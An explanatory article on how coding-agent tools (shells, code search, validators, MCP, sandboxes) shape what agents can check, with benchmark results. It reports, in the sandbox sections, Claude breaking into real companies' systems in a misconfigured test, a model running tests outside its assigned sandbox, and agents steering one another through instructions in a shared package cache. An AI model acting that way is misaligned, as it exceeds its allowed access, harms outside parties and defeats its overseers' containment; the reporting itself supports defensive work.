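# Tool design for coding agents: how shells, code search and validators determine what an agent can check

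## What a coding agent is and what its tools let it check

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools. A developer describes a job, such as fixing a bug or adding an export format, in ordinary words. The model then searches, reads and edits files and runs programs until it treats the job as finished. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI are coding agents. An ordinary program called the scaffold (or harness) offers the model tools, runs its calls and returns the results.

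The model by itself cannot open a file or start a program. It gets information about the state of the code, including whether its own change works, only from the results of tool calls. If no tool reports a fact, the model has to guess it from its training and the text already in its context. The choice of tools therefore determines which mistakes the agent can find before a person does.

### The loop

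*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex runs the cycle. The scaffold assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the list of tools, a note on the working directory and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model either writes a message to the user, which ends the turn, or asks for a tool call, for instance to print the file README.md. After a tool call request, the scaffold runs the command, appends the request and its output to the prompt, and sends the prompt back. The model can now read the file's contents and chooses again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

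*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents a teaching agent called Ark whose entire loop takes 18 lines of Python. On each pass, the program asks the model for its next tool request. If the request is "finish", the program handles the proposed patch (a file that lists which lines to change) and stops. Otherwise it runs the tool and stores the request and the output in a list. A cap on the number of passes stops an agent that never finishes. The loop does not make the model run a test before it finishes; Ark relies on a sentence in the instructions for that.

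The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the scaffold has to resend whatever the model still needs. The context window, the most text a model can handle in one call, limits how much the scaffold can resend. Ark resends the four latest rounds in full, with a short summary of everything earlier. The summary lists the files the agent has read and the searches it has made, but it records only whether tests ran, so their results are lost after four rounds. Codex resends the full history until it passes a set number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), then replaces it with a shorter version. An agent may therefore check something properly and no longer have the result some rounds later.

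### Three kinds of tool and one wrong discount

In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source agents and grouped most of their tools under reading, searching, editing, executing and validating. An agent needs reading and editing tools to do its work. The tools that matter for checking that work are a shell, code navigation and a validator. An invented example shows what an agent can check with each.

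A shop sells goods at whole-euro prices. Its file pricing.py contains this function, which takes an order's total in euros:

```
def discount_percent(total):
    if total > 100:
        return 10
    return 0
```

A customer placed an order for exactly 100 euros and paid full price. The owner writes to the agent: "Orders of 100 euros should get the 10 percent discount." Three other files, checkout.py, refunds.py and invoices.py, call the function. The agent changes `>` to `>=`.

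A shell is a program that runs typed commands, and it lets the agent find out what the code does. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists what a shell returns: printed output, error messages, exit codes (the number with which a program signals success or failure), logs, and stack traces, which show where a program crashed. All of it is text, the form a language model handles best. The agent can call the function with 100 and see 10, call it with 99 and see 0, and then run the shop's tests, which pass. This is strong evidence because the code ran, but it covers only the inputs somebody chose. The shop's tests all call `discount_percent` directly, and none of them produces an invoice.

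Code navigation shows where the code defines a name and where it uses it. The agent can use text search, which matches characters, or a language server, a program that analyses the code's structure. In the shop, either one lists the three calling files. When the agent opens invoices.py, it finds the call `discount_percent(total + 1)`, which somebody wrote long ago to work around the bug. With the old function, the workaround gave the right invoice for 100 euros. With the repaired one, an order of 99 euros now gets 10 percent off on the invoice, which shows 89.10 euros after the customer has paid 99 at the checkout. The search showed the agent a third place to look, but because it doesn't run code, it could not show by itself that the one-character fix, though right in its own file, had broken another.

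A validator is a program that checks work against the rules of its domain. Examples include type checkers, configuration checkers and proof checkers such as Lean. The value of a validator's approval depends on the rule someone wrote into it. Suppose the shop has one that verifies, for every possible total, that the discount lies between 0 and 100 percent. The repaired code passes, but so did the broken code, because the rule has nothing to do with the bug. A better rule would require checkout and invoice to charge the same amount for every total. It would expose the `+ 1` without anyone having to think of trying 99. However, the code would also pass this rule if the agent restored the old `>` and deleted the `+ 1`, because both files would then be wrong in the same way.

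Shells, code search and validators overlap in practice. An agent with a shell can use it to run a text search or a proof checker, and most do. Among Rombaut's 13 agents, only Moatless Tools has dedicated validation tools, while the others run their tests and checks as ordinary commands. The three categories differ in the kind of fact the agent gets back, regardless of which program provides it.

None of these tools shows whether the owner wants the delivery charge to count towards the 100 euros. Suppose the function receives totals that include delivery, and whoever wrote the tests made the same assumption. A basket of goods for 95 euros with 5 euros of delivery now gets the discount. The tests pass, the agent has read every caller, and the validator confirms that checkout and invoice agree, yet the shop may be giving away money its owner never meant to give. More checks based on the same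 assumption will not settle the question, but the agent can look for a page of sale terms in the repository, or ask.

### When a check and the work disagree

A false pass occurs when a check passes work that is wrong, as the shop's tests did while the invoices were incorrect. A false rejection occurs when a check fails work that is right.

False rejections occur wherever a test depends on a detail that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an example from pylint, a project that analyses Python code. The request was for diagrams that take account of type hints, which are notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the request, so a solution that does the same work under another name crashes on import, before any diagram is tested.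 A badly prepared environment also causes false rejections, for example when the wrong version of Python makes tests fail whatever the patch contains.

After a false rejection, an agent in a loop has an error message to trace, though it may waste many rounds or break correct code trying to satisfy the test. After a false pass, it reads "all tests passed" and has no reason to look further, so it writes its closing message and stops.

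### Visible tests, hidden tests and SWE-bench

Visible tests are those the agent can read and run while it works. The agent can't access hidden tests, which an evaluator runs on the finished patch. They are hidden because an agent that can read the test for 100 euros could write code that handles only that amount.

Valente's small benchmark for Ark, set in a miniature online shop, keeps visible and hidden tests in separate folders. In one task, Ark had to rename a product-search function. It renamed the definition and updated the visible test, and the visible tests passed. But another module still imported the old name, which crashed the hidden tests. Ark could have found the remaining uses with its own text search.

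Much of the research on coding agents takes its tasks and grading from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which has 2,294 tasks built from the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each task gives the agent a real issue (a bug report or feature request) and a repository snapshot, which is the whole codebase as it stood before the developers' fix. The agent has to produce a patch, and two groups of hidden tests grade it. Fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, check that the patch deals with the issue. Pass-to-pass tests, which passed both times, check that the patch breaks nothing else. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved.

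Three later selections come up often:

- Lite is a set of 300 tasks that Jimenez and colleagues picked to be more self-contained and cheaper to run.
- Verified has 500 tasks that survived a review by professional developers. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains the need with a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library: the hidden test required the exact wording of a warning that the developers had settled in a discussion the agent could not see. Three reviewers judged each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove it.
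- Live takes only issues from 2024 onwards, so that models are less likely to have met the answers in training. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, started it with 1,319 tasks from 93 projects and planned monthly additions. They ran each task's tests several times and kept the task only if the results agreed.

The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists further offshoots for Java, for several languages at once, and for issues that include screenshots.

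Hidden tests also reject some correct patches and accept some wrong ones. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified in February 2026, partly because models had seen some of the fixes in training and partly because the remaining tests still rejected correct patches. It recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes tests in Pro that were too strict and others that covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete work passed. A resolve rate is usually the best measure available, but it only counts patches that passed a particular set of tests, and some of those patches are wrong.

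### Two ways of offering a tool

A scaffold can give the model the same capability in different forms. It can offer a search for callers as a named tool with typed arguments, such as `find_references`, which takes one argument, `symbol`, that must be text. Or it can offer a shell and let the model write `grep -rn discount_percent .` itself.

Agents often get named tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems that Anthropic introduced in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The program that provides the tools is the server, and the agent's side is the client. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client first asks for a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description, and a schema listing its arguments and their types. To use a tool, the client sends its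 name and arguments, and the server returns a result with a flag that marks errors.

The protocol separates two kinds of failure. A call to a tool that does not exist is a protocol error, which the client may show to the model. A call that reaches the tool and fails there, for example because a travel date is in the past, returns an ordinary result with an explanation, which the client should pass on so that the model can correct the call. A well-formed call that asks for the wrong thing produces neither kind of failure. If the agent mistakenly asks for the references to `discount_rate`, another function in the same shop's code, it gets an accurate list of callers for the wrong function.

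The Model Context Protocol version released on 28 July 2026 keeps no session between calls (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a server needs to keep state, such as an open database transaction, it returns an identifier that the model includes in its next call. The maintainers prefer this to hidden session state because the identifier is visible to the model, which can pass it from one tool to another.

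Tool definitions take up room in the prompt, and their order affects cost because providers can reuse earlier computation only when the new prompt begins exactly as the old one did. Codex's first support for MCP listed tools in an inconsistent order, which prevented this reuse. Under the MCP specification, servers should now keep the order fixed.

With a shell, a single tool definition covers every program installed on the machine, and the model can chain programs together. The agent mini-swe-agent has only a shell, and SWE-bench's maintainers use a "Bash Only" setting (Bash is a common shell) to compare models directly. Codex combines the two forms by presenting its shell to the model as a named tool, with typed arguments for the command, the working directory and a time limit. The types constrain only the form of these arguments, so the model still decides what the command does.

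A dedicated test tool gives more consistent results than a shell, but it lets the model check less. Ark's `run_tests` tool always runs `pytest` on a copy of the project, and the model cannot change the command, so a pass means the same thing every time. However, the model cannot use the tool to try an order of 99 euros that no test covers. With a shell, it can try that order, but it can also run only the test it expects to pass. Anyone who reads "tests passed" in the record therefore has to check which command produced it.

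A shell can also delete files or send data over the network, so Codex runs its own shell inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. The sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which, as Bolin notes, must enforce their own limits.

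## Giving a language model a sandboxed shell

A coding agent usually has search tools, an editor and instructions tuned to software as well as a shell, so a good score on coding tasks does not show how much the shell contributed. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed most of these other aids in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*. They gave seven models released in 2025 a bare virtual computer and problems unrelated to software, then compared the results with direct answers from the same models.

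### Seven models and a bare computer

The virtual computer ran Ubuntu Linux, with Python and a few scientific libraries. Each model had three tools: `bash` ran any command, `file_editor` viewed and changed files, and `finish` ended the task. The model had to install any other software over the internet. It could take up to 100 turns and left its answer in a file, which the scaffold collected. Because the models could go online, the researchers reworded the test problems to stop them from finding published answers, and also read a sample of the runs.

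The instructions also told the model to calculate with programs instead of in prose and to experiment freely. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of having a shell and being encouraged to use it.

The mathematics problems came from a 2025 American school competition, and the chemistry and medical questions were multiple choice. Each long-document question came with about 100,000 tokens of text, which was in the prompt when the model answered directly and in files when it had the sandbox. The instruction-following tasks set constraints that a program can check. The table shows how many percentage points a model's score changed when it had the sandbox.

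| Model | Maths | Physics | Chemistry | Medicine | Long documents | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +6.6 | +5.8 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +12.7 |
| GPT-5 | +10.1 | +4.8 | +0.5 | −6.8 | +0.5 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +7.9 | +7.6 | +1.1 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +14.4 |
| MiniMax-M2 | +5.0 | +5.5 | +14.4 | +2.0 | +6.2 | −11.7 |
| Kimi-K2 | +4.2 | +1.7 | +3.2 | −5.0 | +1.5 | +3.7 |
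| Qwen3-Coder-30B | +15.5 | +5.0 | +5.3 | +3.8 | −0.7 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | −13.5 | +2.7 | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |

Scores rose in 32 of 36 cases for the six models other than Qwen3-4B, which was by far the smallest. These six gained an average of about 8 points in mathematics, 5 in both physics and instruction following, 4 in chemistry and 2 on long documents, but their average in medicine fell slightly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models explored too little in medicine, since they stopped after 6.5 turns on average. A simpler explanation is that a program can test a numerical solution or count the words in a sentence, but can do little to check a diagnosis.

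### What the models did with it

The researchers sorted the models' commands by matching patterns such as `pip install` or `grep`, and found three habits that nobody had scripted.

The models fetched outside resources, most often in chemistry. In one run, the task gave only the names of compounds and asked for their properties. The model installed RDKit, a chemistry library, but it would not load because it conflicted with the installed version of NumPy. The model then installed Java and OPSIN, a program that converted the names into molecular structures.

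Models also used the shell to manage files. Given long industry reports, a model searched for a keyword with `grep`, printed only the lines around each match, and wrote a script to extract the rest.

Models also ran code, most often in mathematics, where 43 percent of turns involved computation. The clearest case of a model checking its own work comes from an instruction-following task that asked for three sentences on medieval history with equal numbers of characters and no words in common. The model wrote a short program to measure its draft. The sentences had 90, 95 and 91 characters, and two of them shared the word "the". It then wrote a second program that combined sentence parts and found 363 combinations that met both conditions. A model that could only write text would have had to count the characters without running code, which language models do poorly.

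Working in a sandbox uses more tokens, except where files replace a long prompt. Qwen3-Coder used about 103,000 tokens per long-document question when it answered directly and 13,000 with the sandbox. Across all six domains, the four models that Cheng and colleagues measured used 16% to 51% fewer tokens with the sandbox, because of the long-document questions. On the other five domains together, token use rose by a factor of about 1.2 for MiniMax-M2 and Kimi-K2, 2.4 for DeepSeek and almost 6 for Qwen3-Coder.

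Some models scored much higher when the documents were in files instead of the prompt. Claude had the sandbox in both cases, but scored 61.8 percent with the documents in files and 11.9 percent with them in the prompt. This may be partly because the whole run was capped at 131,072 tokens, and documents in the prompt would have used most of those before the model issued a command.

### Why the smallest model did worse, and what training changed

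Qwen3-4B scored 46.0 percent in mathematics without the sandbox and 32.5 percent with it. It took 23.7 turns per task, almost twice the other models' average, but each of the three useful habits accounted for less than 3 percent of those turns. Cheng and colleagues describe this as wandering, meaning that the model kept issuing commands unrelated to the problem.

Skill with a terminal seems to matter more than skill at mathematics in determining whether a model benefits from the sandbox. Qwen3-Coder, a model specialised for code, scored only 26.0 percent on the mathematics problems without tools, well below Qwen3-4B, but it gained more from the sandbox than any other model. The evidence is thin, though, because only one model, Qwen3-4B, did worse overall with the sandbox.

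The researchers then tried to teach the skill through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. The tasks were questions about encyclopedia entries, fiction, news and exam material. The background text was stored in files, either split into pieces or mixed with irrelevant ones, so the model had to search for it. The reward depended only on the final answer.

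After this training, Qwen3-4B scored 53.3 percent in mathematics with the sandbox, and its average number of turns fell from 23.7 to 7.0. A control model trained on the same kind of data without a sandbox scored 33.1 percent when later given one, so the higher score came from practice with the shell. Qwen3-4B's direct answers in mathematics also improved, from 46.0 to 51.0 percent, and contained almost twice as many phrases like "let's verify". Qwen3-Coder, which was already competent with a terminal, gained 12 points on long documents. Its scores in the other non-coding domains changed by less than 3 points each, and two of those scores fell.

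Training in the sandbox to find facts in a folder of documents makes a small model much better at using a computer, but it improves software repair only modestly. On SWE-bench Verified, this training raised Qwen3-4B from 11.2 to 12.8 percent and Qwen3-Coder from 45.0 to 48.0 percent, while training without a sandbox raised them to 12.8 and 47.6 percent. Training Qwen3-4B in the sandbox on software tasks instead raised its score to 17.4 percent.

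### How a shell tool reports on a command

The scaffold determines where a command runs, how long it can run and how much of its output the model sees. Each of these choices can make a working program look broken or a broken one look fine. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) explains them for OPENDEV, an open-source agent, and Anthropic's *Tools reference* covers them for Claude Code.

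A shell tool can keep one process alive for the whole task or start a new one for each command. If it keeps one alive, directory changes and variables carry over between commands. Cheng and colleagues did this, and Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide for developers who build their own scaffold, recommends it. The process's output stream stays open after a command finishes, so Anthropic's sample code prints a unique line after each command and reads up to it.

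Claude Code starts a separate process for each command. According to Anthropic, variables are lost between commands, and a change of directory carries over only if the command succeeded and ended inside a permitted folder. If the agent from the earlier shop example sets the currency with `export SHOP_CURRENCY=EUR` and runs the tests in its next command, the tests start without the variable and may fail, although the transcript shows the agent setting it. In a persistent session, the tests may instead pass because of a variable that the agent set twenty commands earlier and that the shop's real server does not have.

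By convention, an exit code of 0 means success and any other code means failure. But `grep` exits with 1 when it finds no match, which is often what the agent needed to find out. Claude Code therefore accepts 1 as a valid result from `grep`, `diff` and a few other commands. It treats 1 from any other command as a failure, even from `cmp`, which exits with 1 when two files differ.

An exit code can also falsely indicate that tests passed. An agent that needs only the end of a long test report may run `pytest | tail -5`. By default, Bash returns the exit code of the last command in a pipeline. Here that command is `tail`, which succeeds, so the exit code is 0 even if tests failed. The printed lines still show the failures, but a scaffold that records only the exit code will log a success.

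OPENDEV originally stopped every command after a fixed time. This always cut off development servers, which run until someone stops them. Bui replaced the fixed limit with two others, 60 seconds without output and 600 seconds in total. Python often buffers its output, which can make a working program look idle, so OPENDEV turns buffering off. A test that runs for 61 seconds without printing anything is still stopped, even if it is working correctly.

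Cheng and colleagues let the model decide after 10 seconds whether to keep waiting for a command. Claude Code allows two minutes by default, or up to ten if the model requests more time, and then moves most unfinished commands to the background. The model gets a message that the command has not finished and the path of the file collecting its output. Because this message doesn't show whether the command passed or failed, the agent has to come back for the result.

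OPENDEV checks each command against 16 patterns for common servers and runs any match in the background, where the agent can read the last 100 lines of its output. A running server has no exit code, so the agent has to request a page from it to find out whether it works.

An agent can't always tell from the result why a command was stopped. When an unattended Claude Code session stops a background command at its time limit, the model gets a notice with the reason. Claude Code can also cap the memory that commands use on Linux. If they exceed the cap, the operating system kills one of them, and the result doesn't indicate that memory was the cause. If the killed command was a test run, the agent may well look for the fault in its own patch.

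**Long output.** When output exceeds 30,000 characters, OPENDEV keeps the first and last 10,000. Claude Code returns up to about 30,000 characters from a successful command, and beyond that it gives the model a short preview and a file it can search. From a failed command, it returns up to about 10,000 characters, taken from the beginning and end, with no file. This is an odd choice for checking work, because the agent most needs detail when tests fail. If forty tests fail, the output will still include the summary at the end, but the first useful error message may be in the part that was cut. The agent can avoid this by running one test at a time, or by writing the output to a file and searching it.

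### Keeping the commands inside a boundary

A sandbox lets an agent run commands without approval inside fixed limits. In Codex, the limits also apply to any programs those commands start, including package managers and test runners, OpenAI explains. Network access is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Codex had no sandbox on Windows when the engineer David Wiesen joined the team in 2025. Windows users had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access, Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*.

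Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. By default, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, a sandboxed command can write to the working directory, a temporary directory and any folders the user has added. But it can read most of the machine, including files that hold login keys, and it inherits any secrets in Claude Code's environment variables. Its network connections go through a proxy that checks each address against a list of allowed hosts, which starts empty. These limits cover only shell commands, so Claude Code's Read tool can still read a file the user has blocked in the sandbox unless a separate permission rule prevents it.

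The strength of the boundary depends on what enforces it. Claude Code relies on restrictions that the operating system places on ordinary processes. A container, such as the Docker containers in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, gives processes their own file system but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in that kernel can let a process escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is isolated by the hardware, and a microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine. In *A field guide to sandboxes for AI*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) summarises a guide by Luis Cardoso that draws this distinction and also covers gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between the program and the host, and WebAssembly, which confines code within a single runtime program.

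Companies use different kinds of sandbox for different products. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic uses gVisor for its Claude.ai website and a full virtual machine for Claude Cowork. Docker chose microVMs for its hosted agent sandboxes, according to InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026).

A strong barrier does not help if it is misconfigured. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed security tests in which Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, although the sandbox was connected to the internet. Claude treated real companies' systems as part of the exercise and broke into them.

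*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes a setup in which the agent and its commands run in different places. The agent, which can be Claude Code, Codex or a smaller one called Pi, runs on the user's computer and plans the work there. It sends each command to a sandbox server, which runs the command in a separate Linux system and returns the output. That system can access only the folders the user has shared with it, and has no network access unless the user turns on a proxy with a list of allowed hosts. If a command needs a password for an outside service, the proxy adds it to the outgoing request, so the password never enters the sandbox.

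Willison considered putting the agent inside the sandbox too, as some services do. He decided against it because an agent there can alter itself or its surroundings, and because the boundary is easier to audit when only commands run behind it. Another advantage is that the limits hold whatever the model does, which matters most with small, cheap models. They make more mistakes and are more likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page or file.

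### When correct code fails in the sandbox

The more restricted a sandbox is, the less it resembles the environment where the software will run. *External sandboxes split agent reasoning from execution* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that tests tend to fail because they cannot reach a database or an internal service, and that developers then tend to open network access gradually until little isolation remains.

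Take the shop again. Suppose the owner adds a test that looks up a 200-euro order in the database and works out the refund, which should be 180 euros after the discount. The database runs on the owner's laptop at the address `localhost`. The agent makes its repair and runs the tests in a virtual machine, where `localhost` means the virtual machine itself. No database is running there. Shortened, the output reads:

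```
ERROR at setup of test_refund_200_euro_order
psycopg2.OperationalError: connection to server at
"localhost" (127.0.0.1), port 5432 failed: Connection refused
6 passed, 1 error
```

Several details suggest that the repair didn't cause the problem. `pytest` reports an "error" instead of a "failure" because something went wrong during test setup, before the test computed any refund. The message describes a refused connection to port 5432, which PostgreSQL usually uses. A wrong refund would have produced a line such as `assert 200 == 180`. `pytest` returns exit code 1 in both cases, so the code doesn't help distinguish them.

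The agent can confirm the diagnosis by restoring the original code and running the same test. If the same error appears, the repair did not cause it. The refund calculation is still unchecked, so the agent should report that six tests passed and one could not run. Editing `refunds.py` until the error goes away would be the worst response, because the code was right.

Some programs catch the connection error, so it never appears in the test output. If the shop's code does this and continues with an empty order, the test fails with `assert 0 == 180`, which looks like a pricing bug. Rerunning the original code also gives 0, so the comparison still works even though the failure message is misleading.

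Willison describes asking Claude Fable 5, working in Anthropic's cloud environment, to test a tool that runs small virtual machines. The tool failed with a clear error message, "kvm not available", which refers to a Linux feature the tool depends on. The model correctly diagnosed the failure, confirmed that its environment lacked KVM, and moved the tests to GitHub's build machines, which have it. This meant running the code outside the sandbox it had been given. Willison welcomed that, but someone who had chosen the sandbox to restrict what the model could do might not have.

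A developer can supply what is missing in several ways, each with a drawback. Claude Code lets users name commands that run outside the sandbox, which fixes the test but gives those commands the user's full access. Allowing access to a single host, such as a package server, exposes less but still carries risk. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, points to agents in separate sandboxes that changed each other's behavior by leaving instructions in a shared package cache.

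Installing packages beforehand lets the network stay closed while the agent works. According to *Running Codex Safely* (2026), OpenAI's cloud version of Codex does this in two phases. The setup phase has network access and installs the project's packages, and Codex removes the secrets used in setup before the agent starts. For the shop, setup could also start a temporary database inside the sandbox and fill it with invented orders, so that the refund test would run without touching real customers' data. But if the repair needs a package that setup didn't install, the agent still can't download it.

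The packages also have to work on the sandbox's operating system. One of Willison's three prototypes runs a 32-bit version of Linux in an emulator. If a developer shares a project folder from a Mac, any compiled packages in it are built for the Mac and will not load in the emulator, even though the agent can list the files.

Preparing a separate environment for every project also takes storage space. Cheng and colleagues put the prebuilt environments for one collection of software tasks at 6 terabytes, compared with 1.1 gigabytes for their own single image. Their image could be that small because their models had open network access and installed whatever was missing during the task.

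## The same capabilities offered through six tool interfaces

With a shell, an agent can already read, search, edit and run code, so any further tools may only repackage what it has. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued in *SWE-agent* that the packaging matters, because language models have different strengths and weaknesses from the people shells were designed for. Their agent, which ran on GPT-4 Turbo, had search commands that returned results only if there were 50 or fewer and otherwise asked for a narrower query. Its file viewer showed 100 lines at a time, and its edit command replaced a range of lines and displayed the result. The edit command also ran a linter, which checks code for errors without running it. If an edit introduced a syntax error, the command discarded it and asked the model to try again. On SWE-bench Lite, the agent resolved 18.0 percent of the tasks, against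 15.0 percent without the linter and 10.3 percent without the edit command. Yang and colleagues put the advantage over a plain shell at 10.7 percentage points, but that shell agent lacked the worked demonstration that SWE-agent had in its prompt. With a demonstration, the shell agent resolved 11.0 percent, which reduces the advantage to 7 points.

Agents with only a shell later did well too. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) cites a score above 74 percent on SWE-bench Verified for mini-swe-agent, which the SWE-agent team wrote in about 100 lines of Python. This does not refute the 2024 result, because models had improved a great deal in between and Verified is a different set of tasks. To measure an interface's effect, researchers have to keep the model, the tasks and the tools' capabilities the same and change only how they present the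 tools to the model.

### What existing agents offer

Rombaut counted between 0 and 37 tools in the 13 agents he studied. Aider has none; the user picks the files, and the scaffold extracts the edits from the model's text. In nearly all the others, the model can read, search, edit and run code, and scaffolds with more tools mostly split these four abilities into narrower ones. Moatless Tools, with 37, has separate tools for finding a class, a function and a snippet of code.

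Editing tools have converged more than the other tools. Five of the 13 agents, including SWE-agent, now use string replacement, in which the model supplies the exact text to replace and the new text. Rombaut attributes this to models making fewer mistakes with string replacement than with line numbers or patches. Some scaffolds also match the editing tool to the model. The scaffold in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) contains 15 tools, but a model typically gets only a shell and an editor, and the editor depends on which company made the model.

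Tool descriptions take up widely varying amounts of the prompt. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports 8,700 tokens for the descriptions of Claude Code's 18 tools, 5,300 for Codex's 21 tools, and 240 for a single `bash` tool. Tool counts for the same product vary with the version and the counting method. In *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues found 43 tools in Claude Code's source code. Claude Code can hold back some tool descriptions until the model needs them.

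### Six ways to present one shell

Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, built six interfaces that gave a model roughly the same abilities. The last column of the table shows how an agent might use each one to start looking for the discount code in the shop from earlier.

| Interface | What the model can call | A first search in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Shell only | `bash` | `grep -rn discount_percent .` |
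| Named tools | `bash`, `search`, `view`, `str_replace`, `create` | `search` with the text "discount_percent" |
| Plain-language search | `bash` and a search tool that accepts a description | "Code that works out a customer's discount" |
| Python | Blocks of Python code, without `bash` | A loop that opens each file and prints matching lines |
| Hypothesis tracker | `bash` and a tool that records a hypothesis and its status | `grep`, after recording "the comparison leaves out 100" |
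| Scratchpad | `bash` and a tool that stores free text | `grep`, after writing down a plan |

Each named tool does something a short shell command can also do. For example, `view` prints part of a file, as `head` and `sed -n` do. Commercial tools for plain-language search often rely on an index of the code's meaning, which a shell does not provide, so Xu and colleagues left the index out. Their search tool started a second copy of the same model, which ran `grep` and similar commands and returned the snippets it found. The hypothesis tracker and the scratchpad stored only text the model could have written in its ordinary reasoning.

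To check whether Python offered more than a shell, the researchers inspected 100 of the code blocks that models wrote. Of these, 89 did something a shell command could do directly, and 8 were test scripts of a kind that models with a shell also write and run. The other 3 had syntax errors that hid their purpose. The plain-language search differs in that it uses extra model calls on each query, but none of the six interfaces gives access to facts about the code that an agent with a shell could not get.

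The researchers drew 65 tasks from 25 of the projects in SWE-bench Live. They ran Qwen3-Coder-30B, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ten times on each task with each of the six interfaces, for a total of 11,700 runs.

### Similar resolve rates, different consistency

Each model's resolve rate stayed in a similar range across all six interfaces. But agents with the same resolve rate can differ in reliability. For example, one agent might solve the same half of its tasks in every run, while another solves each task in half of its runs. Both have a resolve rate of 50 percent, but only the first agent's successes are repeatable.

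The measure pass^k captures this difference. It is the probability that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent has made n attempts and c of them succeeded, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula counts every possible group of k attempts and gives the share of groups without a failure. With 9 successes in 10 runs, C(9, 5) is 126 and C(10, 5) is 252, so pass^5 is 0.5. The single failed run turns up in half of all groups of five. Raising the success rate of 0.9 to the fifth power would give 0.59, but with so few runs this shortcut overstates the true probability on average.

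If an agent succeeds in 5 of 10 runs of a task, only one of the 252 possible groups of five runs has no failures, so pass^5 is 0.004. Averaged over their tasks, the first of the two agents above has a pass^5 of 0.5 and the second 0.004.

Xu and colleagues found these values of pass^5:

| Interface | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell only | 0.046 | 0.290 | 0.296 |
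| Named tools | 0.106 | 0.304 | 0.313 |
| Plain-language search | 0.051 | 0.258 | 0.314 |
| Python | 0.016 | 0.265 | 0.283 |
| Hypothesis tracker | 0.040 | 0.282 | 0.315 |
| Scratchpad | 0.029 | 0.268 | 0.279 |

Only the named tools raised consistency for all three models. The improvement of "up to 4.7×" in the paper's abstract comes from Qwen3-Coder, the weakest model, whose pass^9 rose from 0.020 to 0.094.

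With ten runs per task, pass^9 scores a task 1 if all ten runs succeed, 0.1 if nine do, and 0 otherwise. An average of 0.020 over 65 tasks could mean, for example, that the model solved one task in all ten runs and three tasks in nine. An average of 0.094 could mean that it solved six tasks in all ten runs and one in nine. So with the named tools, the model could dependably solve a handful of tasks, up from almost none. This gain is real but much smaller than "4.7×" suggests.

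With 30 runs per task, pass^9 for Qwen3-Coder rose from 0.027 to 0.087, a factor of 3.2. For Kimi and Claude, the gains in pass^5 from the named tools each amount to about one task in 65. Kimi's gain was almost the same with 30 runs, so it is probably not due to chance variation between runs, though it could still depend on the choice of tasks. On 72 further tasks covering bug fixes, new features and debugging, named tools raised Qwen3-Coder's pass^5 by 8 to 16 points. Kimi gained about 4 points on bug fixes and new features and nothing on debugging.

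### Fewer broken edits and malformed commands

Xu and colleagues think named tools improve consistency by preventing small slips. With only a shell, Qwen3-Coder made 3.11 errors per run when interacting with the computer, compared with 0.54 for Claude and 0.35 for Kimi. Named tools reduced Qwen3-Coder's broken edits, such as those that leave a syntax error, from 1.64 to 0.19 per run, and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. The two stronger models rarely made either mistake with a shell, so they had little to gain from named tools.

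One kind of error was more common with named tools than with the shell. Qwen3-Coder applied tools to the wrong target, such as a file that does not exist, 0.97 times per run with named tools, compared with 0.52 with the shell. The researchers suggest that named tools check their arguments more strictly, so mistakes that would go unnoticed in the shell produce an error message.

A shell edit can easily go wrong without a message. Suppose the agent in the shop tries to repair the discount with this command:

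```
sed -i 's/total >100/total >= 100/' pricing.py
```

The file contains `total > 100`, with a space before the number, but the `sed` pattern has no space there. `sed` finds no match, changes nothing and still exits with code 0, so the agent may search for a second bug that does not exist. A string-replacement tool can report that it did not find the old text, so the agent can correct the call at once.

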